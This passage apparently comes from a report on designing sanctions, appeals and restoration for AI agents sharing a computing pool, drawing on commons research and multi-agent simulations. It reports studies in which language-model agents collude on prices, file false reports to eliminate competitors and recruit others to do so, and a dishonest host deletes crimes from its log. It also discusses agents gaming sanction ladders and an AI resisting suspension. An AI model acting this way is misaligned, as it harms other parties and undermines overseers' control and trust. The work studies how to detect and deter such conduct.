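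The same caution applies to honest mistakes. A warning is enough for an operator that didn't know its agent had a fault, and expelling the agent would leave the other members without a partner that might have lent them units.

Ostrom found that first penalties were surprisingly low in the long-lived commons she studied. In some Japanese villages, the detectives who patrolled the common land could demand cash and sake from people they caught, while persistent offenders risked ostracism and eventually banishment. Ostrom argued that a large fine causes resentment in someone who broke a rule because of an unusual problem, whereas a small one is enough to remind them to comply. Catching violators also reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying. Software probably doesn't resent a fine, but its operator may, and other operators also need reassurance that they aren't alone in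 following the rules.

One of Ostrom's cases, from the political scientist Margaret McKean, gives another reason for mild sanctions. A detective found about thirty villagers, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. The mild sanction upheld the rule while leaving open whether the rule was wrong. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of Ostrom's principles, accordingly makes sanctions depend on "the seriousness and context of the offense", not only on the number of earlier violations.

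### Evidence from human groups

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly evaluated Ostrom's principles, and concluded that the evidence supports them well. This is weaker evidence for graduated sanctions in particular than for the principles as a set. A commons that has lasted for generations often has clear boundaries, local monitors and a cheap way to settle disputes as well as graduated sanctions, and it is hard to tell from field studies which of these made it last.

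*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that varied only the sanctions. Participants shared a resource and could punish one another, either strictly or in proportion to the offender's history. Graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that groups cooperate more under sanctions they have chosen themselves. Because the advantage of graduated sanctions takes time to appear, it may not help a market whose agents each stay for a single task.

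Economic theory doesn't always support graduated sanctions. Winand Emons showed in 2003 that if people can offend twice and have limited wealth, the cheapest way to deter them is to fine the first offence most heavily, because someone who never commits a first offence can't commit a second. However, the model concerns deliberate offenders, so it leaves out honest mistakes, which are one of the best reasons to start with mild sanctions.

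### How human regulators scale penalties

Human enforcement regimes start at very different levels:

| Regime | Usual first response | What makes it harsher | Most severe sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pyramid | Persuasion | Refusal to cooperate | Loss of a licence |
| European Union cartel fines | A fine based on sales | Gravity, duration and earlier cartels | A fine of 10 percent of yearly turnover |
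| World Bank debarment | At least three years without Bank-financed contracts | Severity, harm, obstruction and earlier misconduct | Permanent exclusion |

The pyramid comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. An inspector begins at the wide base by explaining what is wrong. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the inspector moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. If the firm starts to cooperate, the inspector moves down again. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing first alienates firms that mean well, while relying on persuasion alone lets other firms take advantage of the inspector's leniency. The severe sanctions at the top give firms a reason to cooperate while the inspector is still using persuasion.

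The European Commission fines cartels for a first offence, without a prior warning. Under its 2006 guidelines, the fine starts at up to 30 percent of the sales concerned, multiplied by the number of years the cartel lasted. The Commission adds a further 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales regardless of duration, so that even a brief cartel is costly. Each earlier infringement can raise the fine by up to 100 percent. Companies that fix prices usually know they are breaking the law and take care to hide it. If first offences went unpunished, every company could run one cartel without risking a fine until somebody discovered it.

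The World Bank also starts with a heavy sanction, since fraud and bribery are seldom accidents. Its 2011 guidelines set a baseline of three years' debarment, and release usually depends on conditions such as a working compliance programme. Serious misconduct can add up to five years, the harm it caused up to five more, and obstructing the investigation up to three. A previous finding of misconduct adds ten. The Bank can extend a sanction to companies the offender controls, and other development banks generally enforce any debarment longer than a year. Both measures make it harder for an offender to return under another name.

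These regimes differ mainly in how many violations their designers expect to be mistakes. The computing pool has both mistaken and deliberate violations, so its sanctions don't all need to start at the same step. A slightly late repayment deserves a reminder, but a forged usage record should bring the operator a penalty the first time.

### Penalties that grow when many fail together

The blockchain Ethereum penalizes a validator more heavily when more validators break the rules at about the same time. Validators are computers that agree on the order of transactions, and the owner of each has deposited at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. If a validator signs two contradictory messages, the network removes it and takes part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing.

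Since an upgrade in May 2025, the immediate loss has been only 1/4,096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. A second penalty follows about 18 days later:

loss = deposit × the smaller of 1 and 3*S*/*T*,

where *T* is the total deposited by all validators, and *S* is the part of it that belongs to validators slashed within a window of about 36 days. If they hold a thousandth of the total, each loses 0.3 percent of its deposit. If they hold a tenth, each loses 30 percent. If they hold a third or more, each loses everything.

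A lone validator that signs twice has usually made a mistake, such as running a backup machine alongside the original. If a third of all validators did so at once, they could break the agreement the network depends on. The formula is therefore lenient towards isolated errors, and nobody has to judge intent. An owner also can't reduce the loss by splitting one deposit among many validators, because *S* includes them all. The two signed messages are enough to prove the violation, so the network can impose a severe penalty automatically.

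A similar formula would suit AI agents that run on the same model, since, as Zucca warned, they may all fail together. Operators would have a reason to choose a less common model, or at least to test a popular one more carefully. But the largest penalties would fall on operators whose only fault was buying the same faulty product as many others. If only two or three models are good enough for the job, those operators may have had little choice, and it would be better to penalize the developer.

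### Tests in simulated institutions

Pitt and colleagues tested escalating suspensions in their simulated pool of 100 members, half of whom would take up to 20 percent more than their share. Error also made 5 percent of members take more or less than they intended. A monitor checked a tenth of the members in each round.

In one version, the institution expelled an agent at the first report. In the other, it suspended the agent for 5 rounds, then 10, then 15, and expelled it only after a further violation. Over 500 rounds, agents drew about 1.00 million units from the pool under immediate expulsion and 1.54 million under graduated sanctions, out of a theoretical maximum of 2.00 million. Immediate expulsion had removed far more than half of the members, many of them for mistakes, which left few agents to use a well-stocked pool.

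Pitt and colleagues programmed agents to reconsider their behaviour after a suspension, so reform was partly built into the simulation. Expelled agents could never return. The result shows how much an institution can lose by expelling members too readily, but a suspension of the same length for every violation might have worked just as well.

Enforcement also used resources, at 50 units per check on a member. Frequent checks emptied the pool before round 150 in every trial when all the members obeyed the rules, but roughly doubled the total that agents could draw when half the members disobeyed.

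*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, 2023) makes the missing comparison with fixed suspensions. In its game, 90 simulated agents try to climb out of a pit with 60 levels and must defeat an enemy on each. An agent can stay safe by refusing to fight, which leaves the others in more danger. The only sanction is to deny that agent new weapons, shields and potions for some number of levels, but this also makes it less useful in the next fight.

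The study compared three suspension schemes. Fixed suspensions were always the same length. Dynamic suspensions became a level longer if the agent was unusually healthy and a level shorter if it was unusually weak. Graduated suspensions became a level longer with each violation, up to a maximum. Fixed suspensions worked best at four levels, and the group did worse with longer ones. Graduated suspensions worked well however high the maximum was.

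Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduation is the best strategy, but their results depend on the length of the suspension. All three schemes did equally well when the length was four levels, and the dynamic scheme did best when the suspensions were too short. Graduation helped when the maximum was too long, partly because few agents ever reached it. An agent must serve suspensions of one, two, three and four levels before it serves one of five, so a graduated scheme with a maximum of ten is much milder than a fixed suspension of ten.

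That is still a practical advantage, because a real institution can't run the same group through dozens of trials to find the best suspension length. In some runs, elections also happened to reduce the damage from long fixed suspensions, because a newly elected leader cancelled the ones the previous leader had imposed.

### A ladder for language models that collude

Those agents followed fixed programs. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, language models ran the firms and read about the sanctions in their instructions. Two firms sold the same two products, and each model chose how much of each product its firm would make. The firms could raise prices by dividing the market so that each sold mostly one product. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices, output and profits.

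A program looked for signs of collusion and moved firms up a ladder:

| Step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no charge |
| Fine | 35 percent of the round's profit, then 75 percent, then 100 percent, with a minimum of $200 |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |

A firm could climb down again. Two rounds of improvement earned it a credit that reduced a fine, and warnings expired.

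Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs with no rules, 44.4 percent with a written ban and 5.6 percent with the ladder, with 90 runs in each condition. Average collusion fell in all six combinations of models. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 suspension requests because the signs of collusion hadn't lasted long enough.

The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can succeed with language models where a written ban fails. It does not isolate the effect of graduating the sanctions, because no group of firms faced a flat fine. The runs averaged nearly five fines each, and a fine could take a firm's whole profit for the round, so the size of the fines may have mattered far more than starting with mild sanctions.

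The notices make the result harder still to interpret. They included advice to "diversify across commodities", meaning to sell both products. The program that detected collusion measured how specialised the firms were and how far one firm dominated each product, and the researchers used the same measures to judge success. A firm that followed the advice would therefore look less collusive, even if it competed no harder. Total profits fell by 16 percent, from about $79,800 to $66,800, which suggests more competition, but the fines may explain some of the fall. A better test would keep the notices and the detector, replace the ladder with a flat fine that collects about as much in total, and compare the prices customers pay under each system of fines.

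### Separating faulty agents from dishonest ones

None of these ladders takes into account why an agent keeps breaking a rule, so a faulty agent can move up one as fast as an agent that cheats. Johnson (2026) proposes a separate process for faulty agents in *Deliberative Curation*, a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge.

Johnson's ordinary ladder of sanctions starts with warnings, followed by limits on an agent's activity, loss of privileges and finally a ban. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count for more. At the higher steps, the institution notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it. The ladder is meant to deter agents that remember their sanctions and operators that pay attention. If the agent doesn't remember and the operator doesn't pay attention, the limits on activity still contain the agent.

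A faulty agent goes into quarantine instead. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but nothing goes on its record. The operator can request quarantine by reporting the fault. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, it moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions, so the institution doesn't have to review its bad work forever.

Johnson would distinguish faults from intentional violations by the pattern of errors. Random errors suggest a fault, while a consistent bias against good contributions suggests intent. This test could misclassify both, because many software faults produce regular errors, such as a clock that is always ten seconds slow, and a dishonest agent could add some random errors to its work to get the milder treatment. The time limit at least prevents the agent from doing so indefinitely.

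Johnson simulated the rules with 100 agents over 500 rounds, including a scenario in which only a quarter of the agents were honest. No agent accumulated enough violations to trigger a sanction, and switching the sanctions off did not change any of the results. Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have reduced the influence of bad agents before sanctions became necessary, or that the thresholds were too lenient. However, the results also list 3 to 7 percent of honest and faulty agents as having received a serious sanction, which is hard to reconcile with the report that none was triggered. The ladder and the quarantine therefore remain untested.

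### What a mild start costs the pool

A mild first step lets a deliberate violator keep some of its gains, and the pool can work out how much. Suppose each overdraw brings an agent 10 units of work, close to the 9.5 in the earlier example, and the pool detects half of them. The first detection brings a warning, the second costs 10 units, the third costs 40, and the fourth brings exclusion. On average, the agent overdraws twice for each detection, so it gains 20 units each time:

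| Detection | Total gain | Total penalties | How far ahead the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Third | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Fourth | 80 | 50 | 30, but excluded |

If the agent can't return under a new name and values its place, it does best to stop after the second detection, because another overdraw would bring it 10 units but carry an even chance of losing 40. The pool loses something by being lenient, but only once, and it keeps a member that now obeys.

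An agent that can return under a new name does better by leaving after the second detection, 30 units ahead, and starting again with a clean record. Staying until exclusion also leaves it 30 units ahead but takes about eight overdraws instead of four. The ladder therefore works only if re-entry costs more than 30 units. If re-entry costs less than 10, leaving right after the first warning is even more profitable.

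An agent that leaves before exclusion would get an ordinary deposit back, so the deposit doesn't deter it from rejoining with a clean record. The pool would have to keep the deposits of members that leave with recent violations, or charge an entry fee that honest newcomers also pay. Recording violations under the operator's name makes both measures unnecessary and prevents an operator with ten agents from collecting ten free warnings.

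The required price depends heavily on detection:

| Share of overdraws detected | Furthest ahead the agent gets on average | Re-entry must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 30 | 30 |
| A quarter | 110 | 110 |

Imposing the heaviest penalty first, as Emons's result might suggest, would not reduce what a repeat violator gains. Penalties of 40, 10 and 0 still add up to 50, so an agent that stays until it is excluded would again come out 30 ahead. Compensation would reduce the gain. If the agent also had to give 10 units to those it harmed each time it was detected, it would never be more than 10 ahead on average. A careless operator would have little reason to object, since repairing damage is not a punishment.

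*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes a simpler ladder with a similar gap. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and their payoffs are years in jail. Betraying a cooperative partner saves a player one year, but each betrayal adds *λk* years, where *k* is the number of earlier betrayals and *λ* sets the severity. Betrayal stops being worthwhile once *λk* is greater than 1. If *λ* is 0.4, the first three betrayals add 0, 0.4 and 0.8 years, so the player still gains from each of them. The fourth adds 1.2 years, which is more than it saves.

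Harré expects AI systems that plan ahead to avoid even the early violations, because penalties accumulate. But in this model, earlier betrayals only increase the penalty for further betrayals. If the partner doesn't retaliate, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to commit the three profitable betrayals and then stop.

### A single catastrophic violation

Escalating sanctions rely on dealing with the same violator more than once. An agent that deletes a rival operator's research archive may never break another rule, because it has already achieved its goal, and a warning would impose no penalty on it. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised this objection to the regulatory pyramid in 2008, arguing that a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels when the risks are potentially catastrophic.

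A ladder that counts only repetition also creates a danger at the top. An agent with three detections faces exclusion for any further violation, so a small overdraw and a deleted archive would cost it the same. It is in the position of Stigler's thief. The pool can avoid this by taking account of both seriousness and repetition:

| Violation | First detection | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
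| Overdrawing | Warning | 10 units | 40 units | Exclusion |
| Killing another operator's job | 40 units | Suspension | Exclusion | |
| Deleting or leaking another operator's data | Exclusion, loss of the deposit and a claim against the operator for the damage | | | |

All three rows would also require compensation. An agent one step from exclusion now has more to lose by deleting the archive than by overdrawing, because its operator loses the deposit only for the deletion.

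A wrongful finding does more harm when the first sanction is severe, so severe first sanctions need stronger proof, which takes time to gather. The pool can separate containment from punishment by suspending the agent as soon as the evidence looks serious and deciding on exclusion and the deposit later. An honest operator whose agent is wrongly suspended for a few hours loses some work, and the pool could compensate the operator for it.

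An agent can delete an archive in seconds, so even an immediate suspension may be too late, and the damage may exceed anything the agent's operator can pay. For violations like these, the pool should rely on regimentation wherever it can, for example by denying agents permission to delete another operator's archive, which no working agent needs.

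## Proving violations, hearing appeals and restoring agents

Suspending an agent before deciding its case is fair only if somebody then decides the case. Suppose the weather agent's forecasting job stops halfway through the night, which destroys 12 units of work. The weather agent reports that the mapping agent, which belongs to another operator, stopped the job. The scheduler immediately withdraws the mapping agent's permission to stop jobs. The usage record contains a stop command with the mapping agent's key, so a reviewer finds a violation. The penalty for stopping another operator's job is 40 units for a first violation. The scheduler deducts this penalty and the 12 lost units, 52 in total, from the mapping agent's next allowances and gives the 12 to the weather agent.

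The mapping agent's operator appeals, showing that the scheduler had listed the job as abandoned because a status message arrived late, and that the rules let any agent clear abandoned jobs. The appeal panel cancels the finding and restores the mapping agent's units, permission and clean record. The weather agent keeps its 12 units, which the pool now pays because the pool's scheduler caused the loss.

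| Stage | Who could do it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Any agent, operator or outsider who suffers harm | A false report against a competitor |
| Interim suspension | The scheduler | It drags on and becomes a penalty without a finding |
| Evidence | Record-keepers at all three operators | One of them alters the record |
| Finding | An AI reviewer for small cases, people for serious ones | The reviewer favours one side |
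| Sanction | The scheduler | It is harsher than the finding supports |
| Appeal | People who had no part in the finding | They depend on the party whose decision they review |
| Restoration | The scheduler, on the panel's order | The agent returns with the same fault, or never returns |

The pool has only three operators. Two are parties to this case, and the third gains if either rival loses units, so the panel needs a judge from outside the pool. For high-value deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with each other, recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance. It notes that people can then undo a bad deal, but only at human speed. By the time they do, agents may have made hundreds more deals.

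People outside the institution have the hardest time starting a case. The clinic that lost its records in an overload can't see the pool's logs and may not know that an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that without notice and an identifier for the action, such people can't find the process they want to contest. The paper surveyed technical work on agents and found only two items that clearly described how to recover from an action or roll it back.

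### False reports against competitors

Agents can also use the reporting system as a weapon. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings:

| Setting | What the agents do | How they gain | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16 to 64 agents post advertisements | 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post | Meta's advertising policies |
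| Chatbots | 16 to 64 agents answer users' requests in pairs | Five simulated users choose the better answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | 4 to 20 agents fish in one lake | Each keeps its catch, but overfishing can destroy the stock | A United Nations code for fisheries |

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. Half the agents were compliant and half were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the misaligned agents by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, on examples of bad advice and insecure code that were unrelated to the three settings. They made others by telling them to win at all costs, hinting that they could misuse reports, or ordering them to do so.

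Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed mostly false reports, and compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. Nobody had trained these agents to lie about competitors, but some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate one. A few also tried to recruit other agents to file reports. The result held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with a different base model.

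In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of whoever takes too many fish. This suggests the computing pool can trust reports of overdrawing, which harms the reporter, more than reports that a competitor broke a rule that affects nobody else. But the pool should not rely on this difference alone, because agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

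### Scoring the reporters

One remedy for false reports is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and decide whether the agent had broken a rule. This requires one check per report, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round. A harsher version removes any agent whose report fails the check, whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake.

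Their alternative gives each reporter a reliability score, based on the number of its reports that proved valid, *v*, and false, *f*:

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused. The system runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3, then resets the total to zero. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor score has to report the accused repeatedly or needs other agents to report it too.

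This symmetric rule lets an agent hide false reports among valid ones. After 10 valid and 10 false reports, its score is 12/23, or about 0.52, and two reports at that score still trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report count more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the tenth as 30. The ten together count as 165, which lowers the score to 12/178, or about 0.07.

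| How false reports count | Score after 10 valid and 10 false reports | Reports at that score that trigger a check | Valid reports needed to offset the 10 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once each | 0.52 | 2 | 20 |
| Three times each | 0.28 | 3 | 60 |
| 3, then 6, then 9 and so on | 0.07 | 10 | 330 |

The last column gives the total number of valid reports needed to bring the score back to 2/3. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 or above throughout with 100 false reports under the symmetric rule, but with only 9 under the escalating rule.

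Ye and Steinhardt prove that under the escalating rule, the score of any agent that files a constant share of false reports eventually approaches zero, however small the share. An honest agent that is right 98 percent of the time would fall below its starting score after about 800 reports, a flaw that does not show up in only 15 rounds. A long-lived institution would have to let old mistakes expire and, as with other records, record the score under the operator's name.

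### Where simpler rules did better

Ye and Steinhardt compared how fast each rule removed violators with how fast it removed compliant agents. In their measure, random removal scores 1, and higher is better. Each figure is an average over eight runs:

| Setting and type of misaligned agent | Remove on any report | Check every report | Check, and remove false reporters | Symmetric score | Escalating score |
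|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
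| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

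Removing agents that file false reports was best in five of the twelve cases, more than any other rule. It works well when misaligned agents lie constantly, because each lie gives the system a chance to remove them. But it also removed compliant agents that made a mistake or that the small checking model misjudged, and with fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than chance. Checking every report, without scores, was best in two cases.

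The escalating rule was best in four cases and second in seven, and it never scored below 1.77. Under this rule a false report only reduces the reporter's influence, so an agent doesn't lose its place over an honest mistake. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of misaligned agent to expect, as is usual in an open system. Small differences in the table mean little, however, because the escalating rule scored 2.76 here with fine-tuned marketing agents and 3.40 with them in a separate comparison that used four runs.

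The only sanction in these simulations was removal, and removed agents could neither reply nor return, so every wrongful removal was final. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder sanctions, such as limiting how often an agent may act, which would reduce the harm from wrongful findings but also weaken the incentive to obey.

### When the host is dishonest

Good reporters do not help if whoever keeps the record and judges the reports is dishonest. In the first three studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, one honest system did both jobs. Their fourth study divided the simulated town's ten agents among three organisations. Org C had four agents, including Anchor, whose profile contained an instruction to create conflict.

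In two versions, Org C hosted the town. It ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. Org C was honest in one version, but in the other the researchers programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, to delete those crimes from the log and to regularly accuse innocent agents of the other organisations.

The other two versions had no host. Each organisation checked every signed action on its own computer, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own confirmed the crime. These are the totals for five runs of each version:

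| Version | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, Org C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Agents filed 42 complaints about crimes under the dishonest host, which upheld none of them. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, including 39 against agents of Org C, the host's own side. Those agents filed 15 of the complaints.

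Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the shared record succeeded largely because of its design, which never let Org C decide on its own agents' actions. An honest host did just as well. The case for a shared record is that the other organisations can't tell whether a host is honest.

The design has weaknesses that the study didn't test. Because every other organisation must accept an action, a dishonest organisation could block its rivals' legitimate actions or refuse to confirm a real crime. Two organisations might also conspire to convict an agent belonging to the third, unless they have to produce an entry that agent signed. Since every organisation holds a copy of every entry, competitors can see each other's activity.

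Agents of the two honest organisations continued to report crimes even though their complaints kept failing, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. The researchers had expected them to stop. The agents didn't retaliate, and no agent proposed removing an agent of Org C. An institution therefore can't count on its agents to expose a corrupt judge.

Operators could have noticed the pattern from the results alone, since one side won all 55 of its cases and all 42 complaints against it failed. They would need a list of outcomes that the judge can't edit. Ruan's design for agent societies has a single institution detect violations, apply sanctions and maintain the audit trail. The dishonest host is a good reason to have a separate party maintain the audit trail.

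### What makes a sanction legitimate

Even when a finding is correct, members may have good reason to object to the sanction. In the 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agent societies don't simply need more punishment. They distinguish sanctions from the functions that make them "interpretable, legitimate, proportional, and reversible". They propose testing agents together with their institutions, varying which models take part, how rules are enforced and how agents can repair the damage.

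For an institution, this means giving notice and reasons, keeping the sanction in proportion, and making it reversible where possible.

Notice has to reach someone who can respond. An agent without memory may lose a message by the next session, so Johnson would let agents and operators look up the rules and any current sanctions at any time. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that people need to know that they can contest a decision and how.

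Whoever imposes a sanction should give reasons that identify the rule, the evidence and what would end the sanction. If the mapping agent's operator had seen only an unexplained deduction of 52 units, it would not have known to look for a late status message.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms' restrictions on AI agents should be proportionate and based on evidence of a concrete risk, such as past incidents or safety tests that show a credible way harm could occur. It also warns platforms not to use security as a pretext for shutting out rival agents. In the pool, one failed forecasting job would not justify banning every agent built on the same model as the mapping agent, especially if a competitor proposed the ban.

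Whether a sanction can be reversed depends on what it takes away. The scheduler can return units, but it can't bring back a customer who left during a suspension. The pool should therefore use reversible sanctions while the evidence is uncertain.

More procedure also takes more work. Alexander and Simon point to the test American courts have used since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighs what the affected person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. Suppose a second review takes the pool 2 units of work, one finding in ten is wrong, and the review catches half the mistakes. On average it saves a twentieth of the penalty, so it is worthwhile for penalties above 40 units. Below that, a quick automatic check may be enough.

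### Suspension and deletion

The most severe sanction for an AI agent is permanent deletion. Alexander and Simon ask what the law should allow if some future AI systems became natural persons with fundamental rights, a status that they don't think current language models merit. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system but preserves its data, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Their argument has five steps:

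1. An AI person would plausibly have a right to continued existence, which protects it from permanent deletion and protects its stored state and identity.
2. A suspension that preserves the system's parameters and current state leaves all of this intact.
3. Suspension therefore restricts only the system's liberty.
4. The law already restricts people's liberty to protect others, for example through quarantine, if the authorities follow a fair procedure.
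5. The law requires the mildest measure that is adequate, and suspension is adequate in almost every dangerous situation.

If this is right, the state could require an off-switch in every AI person but would find it much harder to justify deleting one. This difficulty doesn't arise for AI-run companies, because states can already dissolve the companies they create.

Alexander and Simon respond to the objection that people might be unable to switch off a dangerous AI system if AI systems had rights. They attribute this objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others. Opponents of AI personality share this fear of losing control. Alexander and Simon reply, in part, that a system can be suspended before its hearing. A monitoring AI without rights of its own would quickly suspend a system that showed signs of danger, and a board of humans and AI persons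 would then review the case. Because the suspended system could not speak, a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it.

They also argue that rights could make suspension easier, because a system that expects to return has less reason to resist. Kaal makes a similar argument about reputation records. But a system trying to influence an election next week would still have reason to resist a month's suspension, because it would miss the election.

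Their criteria for natural personality may also include moral alignment, so a system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, and its rights would not prevent its deletion. This answers the objection in the most dangerous cases, but someone would still have to make the difficult decision about which systems qualify.

The second and fifth steps are the most open to doubt. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and say the system gives up no future opportunities. But a system that returns after ten years may find that its projects have ended and its partners have moved on. They accept that permanent suspension would amount to deletion, so they want regular reviews at which the government might have to justify continuing a suspension. Suspension may also be inadequate, because someone could steal a stored system or release it by mistake, and they concede that some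 risk would remain. They also expect suspending systems for what they might do to be the most controversial part of the plan.

They argue that storage is affordable, citing Anthropic's commitment to keep the parameters of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That commitment doesn't establish that storing agents is affordable, because thousands of agents may run on one model, each with its own memory and unfinished work to store.

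Suspending an agent is usually better than deleting it, even if the agent has no rights. If the pool had deleted the mapping agent, it would have lost the agent's memory of the scheduler's list, which helped to prove the agent's innocence. When an agent did commit the violation, investigators can also examine the stored copy to look for the fault.

### What an appeal protects

An appeal would be useful even if the mapping agent had no interests of its own, because its operator could lose 52 units and perhaps some customers. A lender that sees the violation on the agent's record may also refuse a safe loan. The panel should hear the weather agent's side as well, since the weather agent would lose its compensation if the panel overturned a correct finding.

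An appeal can also improve the rules. The scheduler would have kept listing live jobs as abandoned if nobody had challenged the finding. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a duty to answer substantial points and a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting changes to the rules. It also cites research on online platforms' oversight bodies, which have improved transparency but can be less independent because they rely on the companies that set them up.

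Appeals can even strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example of an agent with a record worth 100 units, violators lost the record 30 percent of the time and innocent agents 15 percent. The expected extra loss from misconduct was 15 units, too little to outweigh a gain of 20. Suppose appeals overturn two-thirds of the wrongful sanctions and a tenth of the correct ones. The rates then fall to 27 and 5 percent, and the expected extra loss rises to 22 units, which is more than the gain.

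Operators won't appeal every mistake, however. If an appeal takes an hour of someone's time and a new agent costs almost nothing, an operator may replace the agent and leave the wrong finding in place. The pool should therefore let other affected parties appeal, and it should review a random sample of uncontested cases.

Agents that report violations also need protection from retaliation, since sanctioned agents in the simulated town attacked agents that had reported them. The pool could withhold the reporter's name from the accused agent but give it to the panel, which needs to know whether the reporter is a competitor. In a small pool, the accused agent may still guess who reported it.

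### Restoring an agent

If an agent is wrongly found to have committed a violation, the pool should immediately restore everything the agent lost and tell anyone who relied on the old record. Restoration should depend on repair if the finding was correct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each party dealing with an agent limit what it lets the agent do in proportion to a verified breach, and lift the limits after a remedy.

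The proposal draws on the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in the Congo who secretly set his net in front of everyone else's. Even the lowest-ranking members of the band could join in shaming him, and the sanction ended when he rejoined the band. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an AI agent's later conduct.

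Serving a sanction is poor evidence that an agent has changed, since Anchor usually committed another crime within a simulated hour. A better test is whether the operator has corrected the cause, such as a bad instruction or an unnecessary permission, and whether the agent then behaves properly while still restricted. If the mapping agent really had killed the job without an excuse, the pool could return its allowance first, let it stop only its own operator's jobs for 20 rounds, and then restore its full permissions.
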